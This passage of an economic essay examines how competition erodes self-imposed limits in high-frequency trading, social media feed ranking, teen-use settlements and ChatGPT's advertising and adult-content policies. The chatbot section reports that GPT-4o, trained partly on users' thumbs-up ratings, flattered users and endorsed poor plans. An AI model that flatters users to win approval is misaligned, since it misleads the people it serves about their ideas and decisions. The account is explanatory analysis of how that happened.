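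When a faster link appears, the firms must spend again, though the available profit has not grown. Budish and colleagues found this pattern in trading between Chicago futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and a New York fund that tracks the same index. The two prices move together over an hour but briefly separate over milliseconds, and a trader can profit by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the median profit per opportunity hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded.

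*The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) recounts that in 2010 a company called Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster connections soon made it obsolete.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

High-frequency trading firms use very fast computers to place and cancel large numbers of orders. Some of this trading is ordinary market making, so its total volume doesn't show how much sniping takes place. Ordinary market records also help little, because they omit orders that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this problem by using the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to failed orders and cancellations. Their data contained about 2.2 billion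 messages, covering the 350 largest listed UK companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" counted a race when at least two participants tried, almost simultaneously, to trade on or cancel the same quote, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Chance variations in the exchange's equipment sometimes decided the result, and in about 4% of races the winner's message had arrived second.

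These races made up about 22% of trading volume in the 100 largest companies. The average race was worth about £2, but the total came to about £60 million a year in the UK. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that exchanges without such races would reduce investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. This is roughly the cost of trading at once instead of waiting, and on a £100,000 trade it would fall from about £30 to about £25.

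They also estimated that races were worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, or $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on the definition of a race. This figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of UK data, so it is less reliable than the UK estimate. It excludes bonds, currencies and futures.

The London data support the model's account of slow market makers. Firms outside the top six supplied about 58% of the quotes taken in races but took only about 20% themselves. The data fit free entry less well, because six firms won 82% of the races. This suggests that newcomers could not easily join and that the winners may have kept some of the prize as profit. A high-frequency trading lobbyist had called widespread sniping "a myth". The cost of sniping is indeed small enough for a household with a pension to ignore, but it adds up for large funds because they trade so much.

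### What investors gained from automation

The limit on automation had protected floor brokers' jobs better than it protected investors, most of whom had little reason to want the old floor back. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the change from people to computers made trading cheaper overall. Institutional Investor's *Trading Addition by Subtraction* reported in about 2007 that all-electronic systems generally charged commissions of 2 cents a share or less, about half the price of orders that needed a person. Floor brokers had also sometimes enriched themselves at their customers' expense.

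The end of the manual floor may have lowered commissions less than it appears. Average commissions on NYSE-listed shares fell by 20% between 2005 and about 2007, from 4.56 cents a share to 3.65. But commissions on Nasdaq-listed shares fell by 19% over the same period, even though Nasdaq had traded automatically for much longer, so something common to both markets probably caused much of the drop.

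The benefits of automation also do little to justify the later race for speed. Most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when traders still measured their advantages in milliseconds or longer. Investors could have kept nearly all the savings if the race had stopped by then.

### One exchange's speed bump

Investors' Exchange, or IEX, opened as a private trading venue in 2013 and became a full stock exchange in 2016. Its best-known limit is a "speed bump", a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays messages to and from the exchange by 350 millionths of a second. The speed bump protects customers because IEX's own computers receive other exchanges' prices without this delay and can adjust certain customers' orders before a sniper's message arrives. An equal delay for everybody would not change who wins a race. IEX has since added software that predicts when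 a price is about to move.

Rival exchanges opposed IEX's plan, and critics said the delay would create stale prices and opportunities for manipulation. When the SEC (2016) approved IEX as an exchange, it required other venues to honour quoted prices even if a small delay slowed access to them. This gave IEX's quotes the kind of protection that manual quotes had lost in 2005. Without it, rivals could have bypassed IEX as too slow, and the speed bump might have failed even if investors wanted it.

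Finance Magnates' *IEX Group Finally Launches as the 13th U.S. Stock Exchange* reported that IEX had less than 2% of the market and hoped for 5% to 6% within six months. A year later it had a little over 2%. In the third quarter of 2026, IEX reported 4.3% of all US share trading and 8.6% of on-exchange trading. Ten years after the launch, its share of all trading was still below the six-month target, but it had grown in a market that supposedly rewards only speed.

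Its success attracted one imitator, the NYSE, which won approval in 2017 to put a similar delay on its exchange for smaller companies. Trefis' *Why NYSE Opted For A Speed Bump, And How It Could Help* (2017) reports that IEX's market share had doubled in the year before the approval, while the NYSE's had fallen by three percentage points. The NYSE removed the delay in 2019, ending what had looked like the start of a race to the top.

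IEX originally refused to pay rebates, the fees that exchanges pay brokers for sending them orders, but it later dropped this limit. Katsuyama (2017), speaking for IEX in *Testimony of Brad Katsuyama before the U.S. House of Representatives*, said that a rebate was equivalent to a kickback if the broker did not share it with the client. He also complained that exchanges with rebates won more orders despite giving investors worse results. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026) sets out eight volume tiers for IEX, with a top rebate of 23 cents per 100 shares.

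Competition is a plausible cause. IEX says its overall share rose by more than 70% between 2024 and the first half of 2026, which implies a share of only about 2.5% in 2024, hardly more than in 2017. IEX (2024) linked its growth in displayed trading, where other traders can see the orders, to several changes that year, including larger rebates and better prediction software. These figures don't show how much the rebates contributed. But brokers choose where to send orders and can keep the rebate, while their clients bear the cost of a worse trade, so refusing to pay rebates put brokers off. The speed bump, by contrast, gave brokers something they could show their clients.

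### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed removing the race instead of sheltering some orders from it. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction in which everybody trades at a single price. Being first within the interval would bring no advantage. A firm 3 milliseconds faster than the market maker could exploit only jumps in the last 3 milliseconds of each interval, or 3% of all jumps. Even then, competing snipers would bid the price towards the share's new value, leaving little to gain.

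One exchange could adopt such auctions for its own customers, but traders would still have reason to race for stale quotes on other exchanges. Exchanges also have a reason to avoid these auctions. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, found that competition keeps trading fees low while exchanges make money by selling faster data and connections. Ending the race would make those products less valuable, so in their model the wasteful design can survive competition between exchanges.

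Exchanges commonly use auctions to open and close the trading day but trade continuously in between. In 2023, Budish still described continuous trading as the most widely used design. Taiwan's stock exchange switched from matching orders in batches every five seconds to continuous trading in March 2020.

### Trading halts

Halts deal with a different danger, a price that runs out of control before people can intervene. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and a few shares briefly traded for a penny. The NYSE had its own rule for slowing automatic trading in a share whose price moved sharply, but other venues had no such rule, so trading in the same shares could continue there while the NYSE paused.

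The SEC responded within weeks by introducing pauses for individual shares that applied on every venue, and from 2013 it replaced them with price bands. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops everywhere for five minutes. The SEC made this system permanent in 2019. Regulators also tightened the separate market-wide halts, which date from after the 1987 crash. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, as it did on four days in March 2020.

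No venue loses orders to a rival during such a halt, so none has a competitive reason to drop it. But the halts don't affect races that last a few millionths of a second. The only working limit on those is IEX's, which has lasted ten years even though other exchanges don't have to slow down. That makes it an exception to the selection argument. However, more than 95% of US share trading takes place elsewhere, and IEX depends on a rule requiring its rivals to honour its prices. The specialists lost a similar rule in 2005, in a business where reaction time decided who earned the money, and they had almost disappeared within five years.

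## Social media: platforms that tried not to maximize time spent

Unlike the brokers who use IEX, people who use a social media app can't check what its limits do for them. They also don't pay for the app. Advertisers do, so a company that stops pursuing users' time can't make up the lost revenue by charging users more. Katharina Kopp's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (Center for Digital Democracy, 2026) describes young people's attention as the inventory that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sells. Dropping time spent as an objective therefore costs such a company money. Facebook partly dropped that objective in 2017 and 2018.

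### How software ranks a feed

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open the app. There are usually far more posts than anyone will read, so the order matters. Many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, likes, comments and viewing time:

1. The software gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows, and often from strangers.
2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like each post, comment on it or keep watching.
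3. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first.

The company chooses the weights, which determine what the feed optimizes for. Suppose the feed is ranking three posts for a user. The interaction score below counts a comment as ten likes, so it equals the chance of a like plus ten times the chance of a comment. The numbers are illustrative.

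| Post | Age | Predicted viewing time | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin's wedding photo | 10 minutes | 5 seconds | 20% | 2% | 0.40 |
| Uncle's political post | 3 hours | 15 seconds | 5% | 8% | 0.85 |
| Stranger's cooking video | 5 hours | 40 seconds | 5% | 1% | 0.15 |

Ranking by viewing time puts the cooking video first. Ranking by interaction puts the political post first and the video last. Ranking by date puts the wedding photo first because it is the newest. A user who stops after two posts spends 55 seconds in the app under the first rule and 20 seconds under each of the other two, where they probably see fewer advertisements.

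Showing posts in date order requires no predictions, but an account that posts every ten minutes fills the screen, and a close friend's news gets buried while the user is asleep. A ranked feed can correct both problems, so a company that gives up ranking may lose something its users like. To avoid maximizing time spent, it can instead rank posts by some other measure.

### What date order costs

Advertising revenue is roughly the hours people spend in the app, times the advertisements they see per hour, times the price per advertisement. If hours fall by 5%, revenue per hour must rise by about 5.3% to make up the loss. The company can show more advertisements per hour, which annoys users, or persuade advertisers to pay more for each one.

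During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to date order for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. If a company changed everybody's feed, usage might fall more than in the experiment, because friends who visited less would also post less, or it might fall less, because people would learn to write posts that do well in date order.

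The lost time would matter less to a company if users preferred the other feed and chose the platform for it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected with those users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets it selected. People can evidently raise a post's score by reading or answering it without being glad they saw it.

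Milli and colleagues also examined a feed ranked by what users said they wanted. It contained less angry and partisan material, but it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. A platform that ranked by stated preferences instead of engagement could therefore be criticized for reinforcing its users' views.

Guess and colleagues found that switching users to date order had no significant effect on affective polarization, which is how much more people dislike the other political side than their own. But as Milli and colleagues point out, the experiment could not capture how ranking affects what people post. A politician who had learned to write for the ranked feed had no reason to stop when a small share of readers switched to date order. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what one user gains from leaving the ranked feed than of what a whole country would gain.

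### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's early ranking optimized for clicks, likes, comments and total time spent, according to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. On 11 January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would now promote "meaningful social interactions". Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018) described this as the first of a series of design changes. According to Ingram's *Zuckerberg changes Facebook's focus to be more 'meaningful'*, Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook in the short term, but thought the change would be better for users and the business in the long term.

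Three weeks after the January announcement, Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had reduced time spent by about 50 million hours a day, or 5%. WGBH (2018) explained that this drop came in the last quarter of 2017, before the new feed. Facebook had changed its video recommendations that autumn, and Shinal, in *Mark Zuckerberg*, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that it had begun to show fewer viral videos. The drop averaged about two minutes a day for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users, from roughly 43 minutes.

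Facebook's daily users in the US and Canada fell from 185 million to 184 million, the first decline there, according to KTLA's *Facebook Reports First-Ever Decline in Daily Users in U.S., Canada* (2018). Worldwide, daily users rose from 1.37 billion to 1.4 billion. A regional decline of about half a percent in one quarter is weak evidence that the limit drove people away, particularly since most people there who wanted an account probably had one.

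Facebook could also afford the loss, since its advertising revenue grew by nearly 50% in 2017. Much of the year had passed before the video changes took effect, so this growth doesn't show that they cost nothing, but the company was under no financial strain when it made them. Zuckerberg controlled most of the shareholder votes, so investors who disliked the policy could not overrule him. According to *Facebook Aims to Soothe Wall Street Over News Feed Changes*, he told analysts that the time people still spent on Facebook would be more valuable, because "When you care about something, you're willing to see ads to experience it."

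The new feed favoured photos and posts that friends and family had interacted with, and gave less weight to articles from publishers. But interaction is still a form of engagement. In the example above, a score that counts comments heavily raises the wedding photo above the cooking video, as Zuckerberg presumably wanted, but it raises the uncle's political post above both. The score counts twenty insults the same as twenty congratulations. People who want attention learn which posts attract comments and write more posts like those. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* uses Facebook's history to show how little control engineers have over such feedback.

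This was a weaker exclusion than the IRS's, because Facebook only gave one number less weight and another more. Its managers could also change the weights again at any time without telling users.

### TikTok and growth targets

TikTok's main feed depends very little on friends. It shows short videos, many from strangers, selected by predicting what the user will watch. Instagram introduced a similar format, Reels, in 2020. Facebook, which had reduced viral video in 2017, later did the same and began promoting short videos from people its users did not know. By 2026, the technology newsletter Platformer was describing Meta's rivals as largely using the same mix of video formats, recommendation algorithms and push notifications.

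Meta's imitation of TikTok suggests that competition shaped the format of its apps. It is weaker evidence that competition made Meta try to maximize time spent, because Facebook was already ranking posts for that purpose years before TikTok existed. Even without rivals, a social network would sell more advertising if its users stayed longer.

One way to separate the effect of competition from that of the company's own growth target is to ask what it would gain by dropping its limit if every other platform kept theirs. Suppose it would gain 4 minutes a day from each user, taken from sleep, homework or television. Suppose also that when a rival drops its limit first, the company loses another 6 minutes to that rival unless it follows. Keeping its limit then means giving up 10 minutes. An agreement between the platforms would prevent the 6-minute loss, but the company's growth target would still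 give it a reason to seek the other 4.

In 2017, Facebook gave up 5% of the time users spent on it, when public criticism was strong and its revenue was growing fast, and it gained users worldwide in the same quarter. It would have had reason to do the opposite if rivals had been about to displace it. Meta later turned to recommended video when TikTok was a serious rival for young people's time, so competition probably explains more of that decision. But once TikTok had shown how well the format held people's attention, growth targets would have pushed Meta the same way even if TikTok had taken no users from Instagram.

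### Why people use platforms they would rather not have

A company accused of wasting its users' time can reply that they keep coming back. Economists often reason similarly when they estimate the value of a free service by how much people would need to be paid to give it up. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning with college students who used TikTok and Instagram, in incentivized experiments where their answers could have real consequences for them. It compared how much students would need to be paid to leave a platform on their own with how much they would accept or pay for everyone to leave together, themselves included.

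The two questions can produce opposite answers because people who leave alone may be socially excluded, one of the harms to non-users that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. For example, compared with everyone using an app, a student might be $50 worse off as the only one to leave, because friends arrange their evenings on it, but $20 better off if nobody used it. This student would demand $50 to leave alone but would pay $20 for everybody to leave. The usual method would record a $50 benefit from an app that makes the student $20 worse off. These amounts are illustrative, but the researchers found the same pattern in their experiments, with positive welfare on the standard measure and negative welfare once they counted the effects on non-users. They also report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

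College students care unusually strongly about their classmates' opinions, so the result may be weaker among older users. The students also considered a world without the platform, which is a much larger change than putting the feed in date order. Some might wish Instagram didn't exist but still prefer its ranked feed as long as they had to use it.

Still, the result weakens one argument for dropping limits, that customers' choices show which limits are worth keeping. Students may want everyone to spend less time on social media yet be no more loyal to the one platform that helps them do so, because their friends use other platforms. In that case, a low customer premium (*p* in the growth model) reflects how hard it is for users to move together and is a poor measure of whether they value the limit.

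### The 2026 verdicts and settlements

Courts have since pushed Meta towards limits it had not adopted on its own. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent for designing features such as Instagram's infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so the feed never ends, and YouTube's autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. The jury awarded $6 million, and both companies have appealed, according to Scientific American (2026). In May, Meta joined Google, TikTok and Snap in settling the first federal case brought by a school district, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026). The next federal school-district case is due in January 2027.

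The largest case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. The attorneys general of California and other states alleged that Meta had designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and had misled the public about the risks. The states argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta settled on 26 August without admitting wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion and lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as parties. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, while New Mexico and Florida did not settle, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

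TikTok settled with Alabama a month later, just before its own trial, on terms roughly similar to Meta's (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*).

| | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Where the terms apply | Most US states and some territories | Alabama |
| Teenagers' daily limit | Two hours, unless a parent lifts it | Two hours |
| Night use | Blocked by default | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. |
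| Feed | Teenagers may switch to date order | Teenagers may switch to a non-personalized feed |
| Guaranteed payment | $12 billion | About $116 million |
| Further payment | About $5 billion if rivals accept similar terms | $183.8 million if enough other states settle |

Neither company has to stop ranking teenagers' feeds by engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* objects that Meta's agreement leaves important engagement-maximizing features on by default. In Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, the Stanford researcher Jennifer King notes that the agreement does not address infinite scroll. The two-hour cap also does not prevent Meta from designing its software to maximize the time teenagers spend within that limit.

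An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, though the auditor's recommendations don't bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then be no better able to compare platforms, and a company that did more than the minimum would get little credit for it.

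The guaranteed payments are small relative to Meta's revenue. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that the company will pay the $12 billion over ten years. The average of $1.2 billion a year is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Newsday reports as $201 billion. Meta will also lose some of the time teenagers spend on its apps. The size of that loss depends on how many of them would otherwise have stayed for more than two hours or used the apps at night.

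### Whether the terms bind rivals

Meta must also extend its night-time block, tighten the daily cap and pay the states about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become subject to equivalent limits and comparable payments. The limits on rivals can come from a settlement, a state or federal law, or verified voluntary compliance. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the payment a bounty for imposing rules on a company's competitors and knows of no precedent for it.

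Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives a competitive reason for wanting rivals to join: "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." The argument helps Meta whether or not it is true, because it directs attention to TikTok and YouTube. A law scholar writing in Fortune (2026) sees the deal as partly a move against those rivals. Platformer compares Meta's position to a prisoner's dilemma.

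The terms offer some support for this view. Meta agreed to accept stricter limits and pay $5 billion, roughly nine days' revenue, only if its rivals would face similar limits. A company that simply considered the limits bad for teenagers would have no reason to tighten them then. But Meta may have expected that its rivals would never join, in which case the $5 billion made the settlement look larger at no cost. The first set of limits applies whatever rivals do, but Meta accepted it under threat of enormous penalties, so it is better evidence of what courts can force a company to do than of what the company would do voluntarily.

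Several clauses protect Meta if the market changes. A new app with at least 5 million teenage users, who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four consecutive months, could end the condition that triggers the stricter rules. If a state gives another platform better terms for comparable claims, it must offer Meta the same treatment, so a lenient deal for TikTok could loosen Meta's obligations in that state. But if Meta accepts stricter terms in one state, those terms must apply in the others within 30 days.

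States can avoid this bargaining by passing laws that apply to every large platform. In 2024, New York and California passed laws restricting personalized feeds for minors without a parent's consent. Such laws face constitutional objections on free speech grounds. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports critics' concern that some of the settlement's terms would have failed constitutional scrutiny if a law or court had imposed them. *Getting to 'yes' on safe social media for teens* (Zweifel-Keegan) says that lawmakers had long sought such a framework "but could not require" it.

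No settlement yet covers Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat nationwide. Spangler (2026) reported in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* that researchers were still warning on 25 November that Meta's deal would work only if the other three signed on. Unlike a market-wide trading halt, Instagram's two-hour limit does not apply to its rivals, so a teenager outside Alabama who reaches it can still switch to TikTok.

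## Chatbots: advertising, companionship and time spent

ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, carried no advertising for its first three years. Its maker, the US company OpenAI, was funded by investment, subscriptions and fees from businesses, so it had less reason than Facebook to keep users on its product for longer. A subscriber who chats for twice as long pays the same fee and uses about twice as much computing. OpenAI has since begun selling advertising, but says it still doesn't optimize for time spent. It also nearly dropped its limit on erotic conversation.

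### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI was initially reluctant to run ads but did not promise to avoid them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called ads a "last resort" in 2024, which left room for them if other income fell short. The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026) contrasts that remark with the company's later advertising revenue and its interest in a 2027 stock market listing.

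OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January, announced a test of ads for US adults who used ChatGPT free or on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive plans would have no ads. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would label ads and keep them separate from answers, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near topics such as health or politics. When the test began on 9 February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) added that free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

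OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations to select ads, but it designed the system so that ads don't influence the replies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply while another converts the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model also reads the chat and suggests candidate ads before an auction.

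By 31 August, ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users and was earning ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is at most about $1 a year per weekly user, while a Go subscriber pays $96. The ad revenue is also about 0.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Advertisers had doubts about the product. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reported that the price of a thousand views had dropped from $60 to $25 within weeks. Agencies were complaining of poor results days before OpenAI's announcement, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

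OpenAI probably had much larger sums in mind when it gave up its reluctance to run ads. Stan raises the possibility of $100 billion a year by 2030, or about $100 for each current weekly user. Users have not obviously objected so far. In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it wants to expand its advertising and so is not a neutral judge.

Competition contributed to OpenAI's decision to introduce ads mainly by raising its costs. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a company that competes directly with Google and needs billions of dollars from investors for staff, chips and data centres. OpenAI says that ads help pay for free access. Rival chatbots don't directly explain the change, because OpenAI could have earned money from ads even if all of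 them had stayed ad-free. An ad-free rival is also a reason to hold back, since annoyed users can switch to it.

### Anthropic's promise

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep advertising out of its chatbot, Claude. Its announcement, *Claude is a space to think*, rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users did not ask for. The promise was still on the company's website in October.

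Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore stress, habits and other causes, while an ad-funded one would also have a reason to look for something to sell. OpenAI's ban on ads near health topics covers that example, but not a question about which laptop to buy. Anthropic also objects to ads kept separate from the answers, because they reward a company for keeping people in the app. It expects such incentives to grow once they become part of revenue targets.

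OpenAI's first months in advertising fit that last prediction fairly well. It started with labelled ads at the bottom of answers. By August it was offering advertisers custom audiences and purchase tracking, and most campaigns aimed at clicks or results instead of views. It was also planning "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. None of this breaks OpenAI's own terms, which limit how ads may affect answers and privacy but not how important ads may become to the company.

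Anthropic's promise not to show ads makes the most difference to people who pay little or nothing, since OpenAI's more expensive subscriptions have no ads either. Anthropic made the commitment unilaterally and left room to change it, saying it will be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the policy.

### Time spent and daily visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI said that instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks, it cared more about whether people had done what they came for. It also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its January 2026 advertising principles stated the limit more firmly: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI was still citing those principles in August 2026.

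OpenAI also said in its 2025 statement that it paid attention to whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. If people return 10% more often and stay as long each time, their total time in the app also rises 10%, even if nobody targets the length of a visit. A return visit is better evidence of usefulness than a long visit, but people also return to things they would rather use less, like the students who used TikTok but wished it did not exist.

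Advertising makes this limit more expensive to keep. Suppose ten messages cost OpenAI 2 cents in computing (an illustrative figure), and it shows one ad for every ten messages, earning 2.5 cents at $25 per thousand views. A free user who doubles their use then doubles OpenAI's profit on them, whereas without ads they would double its loss. The effect is weaker if advertisers pay by the click, because a long conversation about grief earns nothing if the user doesn't click, but OpenAI then has a reason to prefer conversations about shopping.

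More use may harm some people. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may use it more. But it suggests that a company that tried to increase use would get much of the increase from people who were already struggling.

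### How training on approval brings flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. The company's account of the training, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), shows how an objective that nobody chose can enter a system:

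1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. Reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

For the April update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Two possible answers might have scored as follows, with illustrative numbers:

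| Answer | Score for quality | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Few people would pay for this | 0.8 | 50% |
| The idea has potential | 0.6 | 80% |

If approval counts half as much as quality, the candid answer scores 1.05 and the flattering one 1.00. If approval counts equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.3. The two tie when approval has two thirds the weight of quality. Nobody has told the model to flatter, and the score doesn't include time spent. But a user can rate an answer within seconds, while the café would take months to fail. OpenAI concluded that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

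Flattery also had an advantage when OpenAI chose which version to release. The company tested several candidates on small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. If a company picks five updates in a row because each raises daily visits by 2%, visits end up about 10% higher, and the model has acquired whatever behavior brought people back, even if its training never rewarded that behavior.

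The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed wrong. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. In both accounts, good test results outweighed the doubts. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after loud complaints. It went back to the March version to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, although Altman had called it too sycophantic as well. OpenAI then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

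OpenAI chose the update because it did well on the company's own measures, which could have happened without a rival, just as IRS managers gradually returned to using forbidden statistics without a competitor. Rivals became more important that autumn. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less flattering and pushed back against delusions, but some users found it cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for them. In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told all staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

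This message is fairly good evidence that competition weakened OpenAI's resolve because it was internal and not a public excuse, although a manager may exaggerate a threat to motivate staff. The company let users choose friendlier personalities that month. It still retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 despite protests from attached users, but it had little to lose, since only 0.1% of users, about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate, were choosing the model each day by then.

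The same process could weaken the separation between answers and ads. If OpenAI ever counted advertising revenue when comparing versions of ChatGPT, it would tend to choose the one whose answers happened to lead to more purchases, even if no advertiser had influenced the answers. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for helpfulness. Users can't check this from their own conversations, because a recommendation looks the same whatever measure OpenAI used to choose the model.

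### Companions and adult content

OpenAI limited sexual content before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 an app called Replika used OpenAI's language model to power chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with them. Some OpenAI staff feared that vulnerable people were becoming dependent, while others thought adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

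OpenAI began to reconsider in February 2025, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The revision relaxed rules on sexual and violent content (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the company was already considering a more permissive setting for adults. In July, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added flirtatious animated companions to its chatbot, Grok. In October, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December.

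OpenAI had the idea months before Grok's companions appeared, so xAI at most made it more urgent, although the order of events suggests that OpenAI was following xAI. Altman defended the plan as a matter of adults' freedom. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports him saying that it was not OpenAI's job to police morals. Critics quoted in Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* called the plan an attempt to increase engagement. Turley's warning about competition dates from the same month, so both motives are plausible.

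Other companies tightened or kept their limits that October. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said the company would not offer chatbots for erotica, but Microsoft sells mainly to businesses and had little to gain from them. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, said it would end open-ended chats for people under 18 by late November. Parents had sued Character.AI over harm to their children, so its decision is better evidence of legal pressure than of voluntary restraint.

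OpenAI delayed its adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several obstacles. Models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Advisers warned of unhealthy emotional attachment, and OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. Software that guessed users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time, which would let in about one in ten teenagers who tried if the error rate were the same for every age group. Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for such a risk.

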